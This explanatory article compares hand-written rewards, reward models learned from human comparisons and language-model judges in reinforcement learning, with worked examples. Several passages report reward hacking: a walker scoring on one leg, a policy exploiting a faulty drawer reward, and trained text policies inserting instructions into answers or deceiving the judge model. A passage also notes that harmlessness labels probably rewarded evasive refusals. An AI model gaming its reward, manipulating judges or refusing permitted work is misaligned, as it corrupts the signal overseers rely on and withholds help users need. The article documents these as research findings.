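# Language-model rewards, learned reward models and hand-written rewards in reinforcement learning: sample efficiency and reliability

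## Hand-written rewards and rewards learned from human data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm then makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to train simulated and physical robots, systems that play video games, and the language models behind chat assistants. The reward is the only description of the goal that the algorithm gets, so errors in the reward carry over into the trained behaviour.

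The reward can come from three sources. An engineer can write a formula for it, a model can learn to predict it from human data, most often people's choices between two examples of behaviour, or a large language model can use its broad knowledge of the world, learned from text, to judge the behaviour or write the reward code. These sources differ in how much data they need, how reliable they remain when a system trains hard against them, and how well they transfer to new tasks. The first two are older, and language-model rewards reuse most of their methods.

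### A robot and a drawer

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) presents 50 simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, including opening a drawer. At every time step, the arm's controller receives 39 numbers. These give the gripper's position and how far it is open, the objects' positions and orientations, the same readings from the previous step, and the position of the goal. The controller outputs four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper through space, and the fourth sets the force of the fingers.

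The rule that turns the 39 numbers into the four is the policy. Here it is a neural network, and strictly speaking it outputs a probability distribution over actions, so the arm does slightly different things on different attempts. One attempt is an episode, which lasts 500 steps in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Each step $t$ brings a reward $r_t$, and the return of the episode is the discounted sum

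$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99 in those experiments, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Training runs episodes and adjusts the network's weights to increase the average return.

The amount of data a reward needs depends partly on whether the training algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only from episodes the current policy has just produced. Off-policy methods, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), store old episodes and reuse them, so they need fewer new ones. But they have problems if the reward changes during training, because the stored episodes still have scores from the old reward.

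### Rewards written by hand

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise, which engineers call a sparse reward. It is hard to get wrong, but it contains almost no information. An untrained arm rarely catches the handle, so nearly every episode returns zero and the algorithm cannot tell which actions are better. On a physical robot, even measuring this reward can require special sensors. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists earlier projects that needed accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

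Engineers therefore shape the reward by giving partial credit for progress. The Meta-World formula for the drawer task adds two terms, each worth up to 5 points per step. The first grows as the gripper nears the handle, with horizontal error counting three times as much as vertical error. The second grows as the drawer nears its open position. Both terms reach their full value within a small tolerance and fall off smoothly outside it, so progress raises the reward from anywhere on the table. But an arm that keeps its gripper on the handle and never pulls still collects at least half of the maximum reward at every step.

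*DrawerWorld*, a variant that uses camera images instead of exact positions, has a different reward formula for the same task. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a reward that subtracts the arm's distance from the object and adds a pushing term, with a weight of 1,000, only when the gripper is very close. This reward can run into the thousands, whereas the other reward for the same task has a maximum of 10.

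Such choices can substantially change an algorithm's success rate. A new set of rewards at some point replaced the original Meta-World rewards, and papers kept comparing results across the two without accounting for the change. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reran several algorithms under both sets, with the tasks and the test for success held fixed. On a group of ten tasks, PaCo's success rate was 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones, and MOORE's rose from 61.4% to 83.2%. For MAML, a meta-learning algorithm, the change made no statistically significant difference. How well a hand-written reward works evidently depends on the algorithm, and a ranking of reward sources under one algorithm may not hold under another.

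The history of the new set also shows that hand-written rewards can take many training runs to tune. The designers had based the old rewards on one formula for picking up an object and carrying it over a wall, removing steps to suit other tasks. On some tasks, a policy could optimise the resulting reward indefinitely without reaching a high success rate. For the new set, the designers wanted PPO to solve every task within 20 million steps, and they kept adding geometric constraints to a task's reward until it did. PPO then reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Twenty million steps is 40,000 episodes of 500 steps for a single task, and the designers repeated runs like this while tuning, work that a count of human labels doesn't include.

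These formulas also need the exact position of the handle, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) therefore trains on the success signal alone, instead of the shaped Meta-World rewards, as the more realistic test.

Hand-written rewards can also have loopholes. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on the standard reward from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used collection of movement tasks, and it reached the maximum score on one leg. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better, or while doing it worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It separates the proxy reward used in training from the true reward, which the designer cares about,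 and counts a proxy as unhackable only if raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower it under the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead says hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than some base policy, which in a driving example is typical human driving. By that definition, the one-legged walker would not be hacking if the base policy were an untrained robot that falls over. The looser, informal definition is more useful for comparing reward sources, since a policy can exploit a loophole for a whole training run without ever doing worse than when it started.

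### Automatic checkers and group-relative training

For a language model, an episode is usually one answer. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) treat the prompt as the starting state, each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action, the text so far as the current state, and the language model as the policy. The drawer arm sets four numbers at each step, whereas a model such as LLaMA picks one of about 32,000 tokens.

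A short program can mark some of these answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule for mathematics, which sets the reward to 1 if the checker finds the answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the program against a set of tests. This reward is sparse, like the drawer reward, but it works far better here because a pretrained language model already solves some of the problems, so some attempts earn a 1. A checker can still produce false positives, which are failed behaviours that the reward source scores as successes. For example, faulty reasoning that reaches the right number scores 1, and so does a program that passes tests too weak to expose its bug.

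A 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem every attempt earns it, and on a hard one it is rare and worth learning from. PPO handles this with a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. The company DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

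$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The resulting advantage $A_i$ determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often sample far more answers per prompt with this method than with PPO, because each answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group.

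An error that adds the same amount to every answer's reward in a group cancels out, but an isolated false positive is amplified. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker passes one by mistake, that answer's advantage is 2.65, whereas two correct answers in a group of eight would each receive 1.73. Each mistake therefore does the most damage on hard prompts, where correct answers are rare. The same holds when the $R_i$ are scores from a learned reward model or from a language model acting as judge, because the formula does not depend on the source of the rewards.

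### Rewards fitted to human comparisons

It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can pick the better of two clips of a robot attempting one. The conventional learned reward model is trained on such comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this approach work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and most later methods follow the same procedure.

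1. The policy runs in its environment and produces episodes. Its reward at each step comes from a second neural network, the reward model.
2. The software cuts short clips from those episodes and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far.
4. The policy trains on the updated reward model, its behaviour changes, and the new behaviour supplies the next clips.

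Step 3 has to turn choices into numbers, and for this the authors used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and $R_B$ the same for clip B. The model takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

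and the loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the person chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Two clips of the drawer arm show how this works. In clip A, the gripper hooks the handle and the drawer moves a little, and the rewards add up to 2.30. In clip B, the gripper misses, and they add up to 1.20. The gap of 1.10 gives a 75% probability that a person prefers A. The loss is 0.29 if the person picks A and 1.39 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the gap to lower the loss, and the adjustment is three times as strong after a B label as after an A label. A gap of 1.10 is also exactly right if people prefer A three to one, so the model can accommodate honest disagreement.

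The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding 100 to every clip's total would change nothing. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards before using them to train the policy. They also averaged the predictions of three reward models and favored showing people pairs on which the three disagreed, though this selection rule made results worse on some tasks. Finally, they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of a person preferring either clip at 95% and keeps a single careless answer from ruining the fit.

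The experiments tested this method on tasks that already had a hand-written reward, which was hidden from the system. This hidden reward was the gold standard, the measure of success that an experiment treats as true and withholds from the reward under test. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human labels nearly matched training on the hidden reward. With 1,400 labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher hidden reward, the learned reward did slightly better than the hidden one, perhaps because it gave smoother partial credit. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave mixed results. In Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked better than the game score because labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. Each learning curve with human labels comes from a single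 run, so small differences between tasks are weak evidence.

People needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The estimated labour cost of 5,000 labels was about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the run's computing. On those figures, computing would soon have become the larger cost if spending on labels had fallen further.

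Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it, with poor results. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The early clips showed only clumsy play, which gave the reward model no good basis for scoring skilled play. Labels collected later in training cover the new behaviour that the policy has developed.

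"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tests whether reward models learn better from comparisons between clips or from the clips' true scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because scores vary so much in scale. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

### PEBBLE, and what a label count depends on

Four years later, Lee and colleagues kept this loop but tried to reduce the number of labels it needs. Their method, PEBBLE, has the policy explore without a task before anyone labels anything. In this phase, the policy earns reward only for reaching states far from those it has already visited, as measured by the distance to a near neighbour in the store of past states. The person then compares clips of varied robot behaviour, which are easier to judge than clips of random twitching. PEBBLE also rescores every stored step whenever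 the reward model changes, which keeps old experience usable and makes off-policy learning possible. In a test on a four-legged robot, the rescoring improved results considerably, and the exploration phase improved them further.

| Task | Labels | Who labelled | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Mostly contractors | Nearly matches training on the true reward | Christiano and colleagues |
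| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors | Matches on some games, falls short on others | Christiano and colleagues |
| Backflip | 900 | The authors | Repeated backflips, by eye | Christiano and colleagues |
| Backflip | 50 | The authors | Backflip, by eye | Lee and colleagues |
| Three walking and running tasks | 1,400 | A program | Matches training on the true reward | Lee and colleagues |
| Four simpler Meta-World tasks | 2,500 to 10,000 | A program | Matches training on the true reward | Lee and colleagues |
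| Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | 25,000 to 50,000 | A program | Matches training on the true reward | Lee and colleagues |

The number of labels used to teach a backflip fell from 900 to 50, but the two results had no common score. In both cases the authors did the labelling themselves and judged the result from video. Teaching a robot to open a drawer took 25,000 labels, which would take between 21 and 35 hours at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. Those labels came from a program that consults the true reward and never makes a mistake, whereas a person would make some. A few hundred labels can therefore be enough to teach a simulated animal to run, but they were not enough for the drawer task.

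Two hundred human comparisons were enough to get the one-legged walker walking on both legs. Lee and colleagues take this as clear evidence that human feedback avoids reward exploitation, though the result comes from one robot and the person was watching for precisely that fault. It does show that a person who sees a loophole can mark it down during training, which is not possible with a fixed formula.

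Rewards can also be learned from human data other than comparisons. A success classifier is a model trained on examples of finished and unfinished tasks, such as pictures of open and closed drawers, and its output is used as the reward. No one has to compare clips, but Lee and colleagues object that the classifier captures what the goal looks like and very little about how to reach it, which brings back the problem of sparse rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains a demonstrator's behaviour. This requires someone who can perform the task, and few people can demonstrate tasks such as a backflip with a one-legged hopping robot. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used demonstrations to start training the policy and comparisons to improve it further. This worked on games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a policy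 has to explore a long way before it scores.

### Reward models for text and the KL penalty

The same method, with one or two adjustments, is used to train chat assistants. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version. A language model that has already learned to imitate good answers writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. The reward model is a copy of that language model with one extra layer on the end, which outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss from the drawer example, with whole answers in place of clips.

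Human preference labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between researchers at Anthropic and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers, where chance would give 50%. They then trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparison data. The models' average contradicted the human label on about a quarter of the training pairs. A model trained only on the most suspect pairs did worse than chance on held-out data, and reversing the labels on those pairs improved it. GPT-4 had been used to clean the held-out labels, so the test favours any biases that GPT-4 and the ten models share. Even so, these labels clearly contain less information than the same number of accurate labels would.

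Like the Pong predictor, a text reward model is trustworthy only near the answers it has seen. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the mechanism. The feedback covers a tiny part of all possible text, the network fills in the rest by extrapolation, and some of the values it fills in are wrong. A policy under training will find the ones that are wrong in its favour. The usual defence is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy maximises

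$$r(x, y) - \eta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. An answer that is now ten times as probable as at the start contributes 2.30. With $\eta$ at 0.1 that costs 0.23 points of reward, so the change pays only if the answer scores at least that much better than the alternatives.

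Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the answers varied, when the policy might otherwise collapse into one high-scoring reply, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. If a policy optimises a faulty reward too far, its score on the gold standard first rises and then falls while its training reward keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. The penalty mostly limits how far the policy can optimise the reward, and does not correct the reward model itself.

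In group-relative training, the penalty is part of the loss rather than the reward, and *DeepSeekMath* gives its effect on each token. The penalty pushes a token's probability down with strength $0.5\beta$ if the policy has doubled it since the start of training, and up with strength $\beta$ if the policy has halved it, where $\beta$ has the same role as $\eta$. Some teams omit the penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools in mathematics with a rule-based checker. A checker has no training data for the policy to stray from, which removes one of the two reasons for a penalty, but the other reason, keeping answers varied, still applies.

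### Three meanings of "sample efficiency"

Papers on rewards often describe their methods as sample-efficient, but they do not always mean the same thing. At least three quantities need to be kept separate. Label efficiency is how few human labels are needed for a usable reward. Interaction efficiency is how few steps or episodes the policy needs to learn under a given reward. Judging compute is the model calls and computation used to produce the rewards.

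The drawer task shows how rewards can differ in the labels, computation and practice they require. The shaped Meta-World reward uses no labels and takes very little computation, but its designers allowed 20 million steps of practice. The bare success signal also uses no labels, but a policy trained on it may need far more practice than that, or may never learn. PEBBLE needs tens of thousands of labels for the drawer and then learns about as well as SAC does on the true reward. Its reward model is three small networks, so scoring behavior takes negligible computation, and PEBBLE can rescore all its stored experience after every update.

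A language model used as a judge, by contrast, may need no labels for the drawer task, but a large model has to run for every judgment. Over 40,000 episodes, one judgment per episode takes 40,000 calls, and one per step takes 20 million. Describing this method as "more efficient than human feedback" can be correct but still leave out most of the resources it uses.

Lee and colleagues point out that an algorithm that needs a lot of practice also needs a lot of labels, because people have to keep labelling for as long as the behaviour keeps changing. Labels can in turn reduce the practice needed if they produce a reward with better partial credit. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the Ant robot learned faster from people's labels than from those of the error-free labelling program, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

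The sources of reward overlap more than their names suggest. In PEBBLE's benchmark runs, a program generated the "human" labels from the hand-written reward, so the learned reward model was an indirect copy of an engineer's formula. Christiano and colleagues' reward model for robots was a two-layer network that started from random weights, so everything it learned came from the labels. The overlap is greater for text, where a reward model now usually starts as a pretrained language model. It has already learned grammar, many facts and what a polite reply sounds like, and the human comparisons mainly determine which of these it rewards. Further training on reward labels also turns an off-the-shelf language-model judge into a trained judge, a hybrid that is hard to tell from a reward model that writes sentences. Comparing learned rewards with language-model rewards therefore means comparing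 two quite different kinds of model for robots, whereas for text both usually start as the same kind of network and differ in how much task-specific human data they were then trained on.

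## How a language model supplies a reward

A language model can score every behaviour while the policy trains, label pairs of behaviours to train a conventional reward model, or write the reward formula that an engineer would otherwise have written. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward implicit if a pretrained model outputs the value itself, and explicit if the model writes code that computes it. The choice affects how often the language model has to run, what information it needs about the environment, and where errors can arise.

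### Direct judging

In direct judging, a program puts the task, the behaviour and a question into a prompt, and converts the model's reply into a number. A chat assistant's behaviour is already text, but for the drawer arm the program has to describe the scene in words or send pictures to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) lists some early examples from games. A language model gave a yes-or-no reward in negotiation games, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional game, the reward measured how closely a caption of the latest event matched the goal. None of this requires human labels, because the prompt defines the task. Some prompts add a few examples of good behaviour, and one system that Cao and colleagues describe extracts advice from a game's instruction manual.

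A plain "yes" or "no" discards information. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) ends its prompt by asking whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score:

$$r = p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem, answer, question})$$

Two answers with scores of 0.95 and 0.55 would both get a "Yes", though the model is almost undecided about the second. *Generative Verifiers* uses these scores to rank finished solutions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) has a model compare each answer with a reference answer, and uses the model's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. This extends automatic checking from mathematics to subjects where a correct answer can take many forms.

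The same idea works on a numerical scale. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use judges that grade answers from 0 to 9, and they take the expected score as the reward:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x \, p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the judge assigns to score $x$. If the judge assigns 0.6 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the expected score is 4.2 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 7.1. Taking only the most likely score would give 7.

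In group-relative training, decimal scores usually break ties between answers that would otherwise all score 7, but they also make the algorithm act on small differences. Suppose seven answers score 7.0 and one scores 7.1. The standard deviation is 0.033, so the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones. The update is just as large even if the extra 0.1 came from a quirk of the prompt.

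A judge can also compare answers in pairs. Liu and colleagues set an answer's reward to the share of the other answers in its group that it beats, so an answer that beats five of the other seven earns 0.71. Scoring eight answers one at a time takes 8 calls, whereas comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. With 16 answers, the numbers are 16 and 120. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues ran no larger experiments with it.

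Pairwise rewards also discard the size of the differences in quality between answers. If the comparisons put eight answers in a consistent order, the best one gets an advantage of 1.53 whether it is slightly better or far better than the rest, and even if all eight are bad.

Even single scores take a lot of compute when the judge is a large model that writes out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train the policy, and another four to run the judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge alone took up about 3,840 GPU-hours.

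Errors can enter through the prompt, the model's own biases, and the behaviour being judged. The third problem is specific to judges that read text, because the policy writes part of the judge's input. The policy can therefore learn to include instructions or claims that raise its score, which it could not do if the reward depended only on the position of a drawer. Liu and colleagues saw such answers in preliminary runs and added a rule and special formatting to the judge's prompt to stop them, with limited success.

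### Preference labels and Constitutional AI

The language model can also act as a labeller. It compares pairs of behaviours before reinforcement learning starts, and a conventional reward model learns from these choices as it would from people's. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this method in *Constitutional AI* to train a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers.

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that had been trained on human feedback to be helpful and that also helped with harmful requests. It answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest. The assistant then criticised each answer according to a written principle and revised it, four times per prompt. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, so reinforcement learning started from a policy that already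 produced many acceptable answers.

This policy wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One of these principles is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The feedback model also received a few worked examples. Its probabilities for A and B, rescaled to add up to 1, became the label.

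Such a label is called soft, because it can take any value between 0 and 1. If $q$ is the probability that the feedback model gives to A, the loss for the pair is

$$\text{loss} = -q \log P(A \succ B) - (1-q) \log P(B \succ A)$$

With $q = 0.7$, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores A 0.85 points above B, since the Bradley-Terry formula turns that gap into a 70% preference. A hard label of 1 would push the gap up without limit. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly accurate, in that options given a 70% chance of being better were better roughly 70% of the time.

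This worked poorly when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually named the better option, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers, so Bai and colleagues limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. A 99% label trains the reward model to score the two answers 4.60 points apart, and the limit reduces that gap to 0.41. The limited labels mostly record which answer was preferred, with very little information about how strongly. They gave better results, which suggests that the near-certainty of the original labels was misleading.

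The reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model, then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning on about 1.28 million prompts, so the feedback model did not have to run again. Querying a preference model takes little compute because it reads a single answer, without principles or examples, and outputs one number instead of text. For a chat assistant, it may still be as large as the feedback model. The reduction in compute is greater for robots, where a small network can be enough, as in PEBBLE. Cao and colleagues cite robot experiments in which a vision-language model compared images against a written goal. Training a reward model on these comparisons worked better than using the vision-language model's raw scores as the reward.

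Constitutional AI eliminated human labels only for harmlessness. Its preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and human feedback had shaped the original assistant.

The preference model also inherits the labeller's errors. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent one becomes part of the reward. If the feedback model tends to pick the longer answer, the preference model will learn to score longer answers higher. The preference model also makes new errors when the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the labelled pairs. Bai and colleagues found that too much training produced overly harsh replies, or replies with stock phrases assuring users that they were valued. Either source of error could explain this. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using 16 principles instead of one.

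Human labels can have consistent errors too. Anthropic had earlier asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which probably favoured refusals to engage with the question, and reward models trained on that data probably rewarded evasiveness. If a language model does the labelling, developers can change a principle and relabel every pair without hiring anyone, which was one of Bai and colleagues' reasons for developing the method.

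### Reward code and the Eureka loop

A language model can read a description of the task and the environment and return a reward program, similar to the Meta-World formula for the drawer. The model then doesn't have to run during training. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searches for a good program by repeated trial. One run works as follows.

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions, and some general advice on writing rewards.
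2. It writes 16 reward functions. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 worked.
3. Each working function trains its own policy, and a separate fitness function measures how well that policy does the task.
4. The software selects the reward function whose policy scored best. It records the fitness score and the value of every term in the reward at several points during training.
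5. GPT-4 receives the selected function with these statistics and writes 16 revisions, which go back to step 3.

The loop stops after five rounds and keeps the best function from any of them. The statistics in step 4 help show which term made a reward fail, which a fitness score alone cannot do. If one term hardly changes during training, for example, the policy is not responding to it, and GPT-4 can rescale or remove it. Leaving out the statistics for individual terms lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6%. In one example, with a robot hand that turns an object, GPT-4 changed a scaling constant from 20 to 30, replaced a plain distance with a function that decays exponentially, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

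Eureka automates an engineer's trial and error, but it needs many simulated training runs. Ma and colleagues ran its loop five times per task, with five rounds of 16 functions each time, which makes 400 functions and up to 400 training runs. This was feasible because their simulator ran on GPUs, which can make training up to a thousand times faster. So many runs would be impractical on a physical robot.

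The loop also needs the fitness function, which for many tasks is a simple test of success. Ma and colleagues use the same function to compare Eureka's rewards with those of human experts, although a gold standard would normally be withheld from the search. Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of 29 tasks, but part of that advantage may come from using the same function to choose among hundreds of candidates. Where no fitness function exists, a person can watch the policy and describe what to change, as Ma and colleagues did to teach a simulated humanoid to run.

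### A generated reward for the drawer

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Reward*, publish reward functions that GPT-4 wrote for a similar drawer task in another simulator, ManiSkill2. Their prompt describes the robot and its surroundings as a set of Python classes, prepared by an expert, and lists the usual parts of such a reward. GPT-4's first version for the drawer, without an example to follow, amounts to this:

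```python
def reward(gripper, handle, opening, target, action):
    r = -0.4 * distance(gripper, handle)
    r += 0.4 * (opening - target)
    r -= 0.2 * size(action)
    if is_still(handle):
        r += 1.0
    return r
```

The first three terms make sense. They reward a gripper near the handle, a wide opening and small movements. The last term is a mistake because it rewards a still handle even when the drawer is closed. The expert's version rewards movement until the drawer has opened far enough, and only then rewards stillness.

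Suppose the target is an opening of 0.3 metres and the gripper is resting on the handle of the closed drawer. Doing nothing earns 1.0 − 0.12 = 0.88 points per step. Holding the drawer open at the target earns 1.0, but the policy loses the bonus on every step in which the handle moves. With the discount factor of 0.85 that Xie and colleagues used for PPO in this simulator, an extra 0.12 points on every future step is worth at most 0.8 points in total, which is less than the bonus for one step. The best strategy under this reward is therefore to leave the drawer closed, unless the policy can pull so slowly that the simulator counts the handle as stationary.

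Anyone who reads Python can find this loophole before training starts, which is an important advantage of reward code. Automatic tests can miss it. Xie and colleagues run each generated function and send any error messages back to GPT-4. This reduced the share of faulty code from 10% to almost zero, but the test only catches code that crashes.

GPT-4 did better when the prompt included an expert's reward for another task. Its second reward function for the drawer task gives a large bonus only if the gripper is close and the drawer is open. Some of its constants, such as an action penalty of one millionth, also appear in the expert's reward for pushing a chair, so the method may still rely on engineers' work even though it needs no labels. In a third version, a person watches a video of the trained policy and comments in plain language, for example by asking the robot to use the handle instead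 of the edge of the door. GPT-4 then revises the code.

In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of training runs by testing revised rewards on stored episodes. A reward passes if successful episodes earn more per step than failed ones, with some exceptions allowed. This test could catch the drawer loophole, because an arm that waits on the handle collects the bonus at every step. A successful arm loses the bonus while pulling, and in many simulators the episode ends as soon as it succeeds. However, the test needs both successful and failed episodes, and a policy trained on the faulty reward might never open the drawer. Their method makes one model call per round for two rounds, compared with 16 calls per round for five rounds in Eureka.

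### Trained judges and reasoning judges

An off-the-shelf judge applies the standards it learned in general training, while a trained judge has also learned from reward labels. Papers often call trained judges generative reward models because they give their verdicts as text. *Generative Verifiers* describes the simplest form, in which the model is trained to predict the word "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for wrong ones. It predicts these words as it would any other text, without the extra output layer of a conventional reward model.

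A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. First, gpt-oss-120b, a large model from OpenAI, scored about 164,000 answers, and smaller models learned to reproduce both its reasoning and its scores. This kind of copying is called distillation. The second stage was reinforcement learning with the judge itself as the policy. If $s$ is the large model's score and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's, the reward is

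$$r = \frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

and output without a valid score earns −1. When the correct score is 7, a judge that gives 6 earns 0.99 and one that gives 2 earns 0.69. An unusable reply therefore costs far more than an inaccurate one. Accordingly, the main benefit of this stage was that unusable replies fell from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

These judges needed no new human labels, but they learned from the large model's scores, so they can inherit its errors, as a preference model can. They are also slow. At the highest setting, the judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score, compared with 43 at the lowest. Judges that reasoned longer matched the large model's scores more closely. Policies trained with these judges also received high scores from the large model, but by giving answers that deceived it.

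Another weakness of training a judge only on its verdicts is that lucky guesses earn the full reward. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so a judge that guesses is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, checked whether correct verdicts came with sound reasons. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a smaller model trained as a judge. This was rare in mathematics, because it is hard to reach the right number through bad reasoning.

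This test counted a critique as flawed if Gemini 2.5 Pro found that it did not match what a human critic had written. The researchers checked 49 examples by hand and found that comparisons of this kind were right 80% to 94% of the time, depending on the formula. A judge may also make a valid point that the human critic left out, so the true share of flawed critiques could be lower. Even so, a reader can't assume that the reasoning a judge gives with a verdict explains the verdict.

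The same paper's remedy is to give the judge a bonus when its verdict is correct and its critique also matches the human one. This improved the judges' accuracy, but writing a critique takes far more work than picking the better answer. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without human critiques. Each such addition makes the judge more like a conventional reward model, which needs its own human data.

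### Rewards from images and video

For robots, a reward can come directly from the camera. Most early methods use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It converts an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that matching images and sentences have embeddings that point in similar directions. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as the reward:

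$$r_t = \frac{f(o_t) \cdot g(l)}{\lVert f(o_t) \rVert \, \lVert g(l) \rVert}$$

Here $f(o_t)$ is the embedding of the camera image at step $t$ and $g(l)$ is the embedding of the task description, such as "an open drawer". The description is embedded once at the start, but every image needs its own pass through the network. Each pass takes far less compute than generating a written judgment, because CLIP produces no text.

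The trouble is that an image of a closed drawer also matches "an open drawer" quite well, since both involve a drawer. Most of the score reflects what is in the scene and very little of it reflects progress. One correction uses a second, neutral description, such as "a drawer", to remove the parts of the embedding that have nothing to do with the goal. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests another correction, which measures change from the first image $s_0$ and uses the opposite instruction $x_0$:

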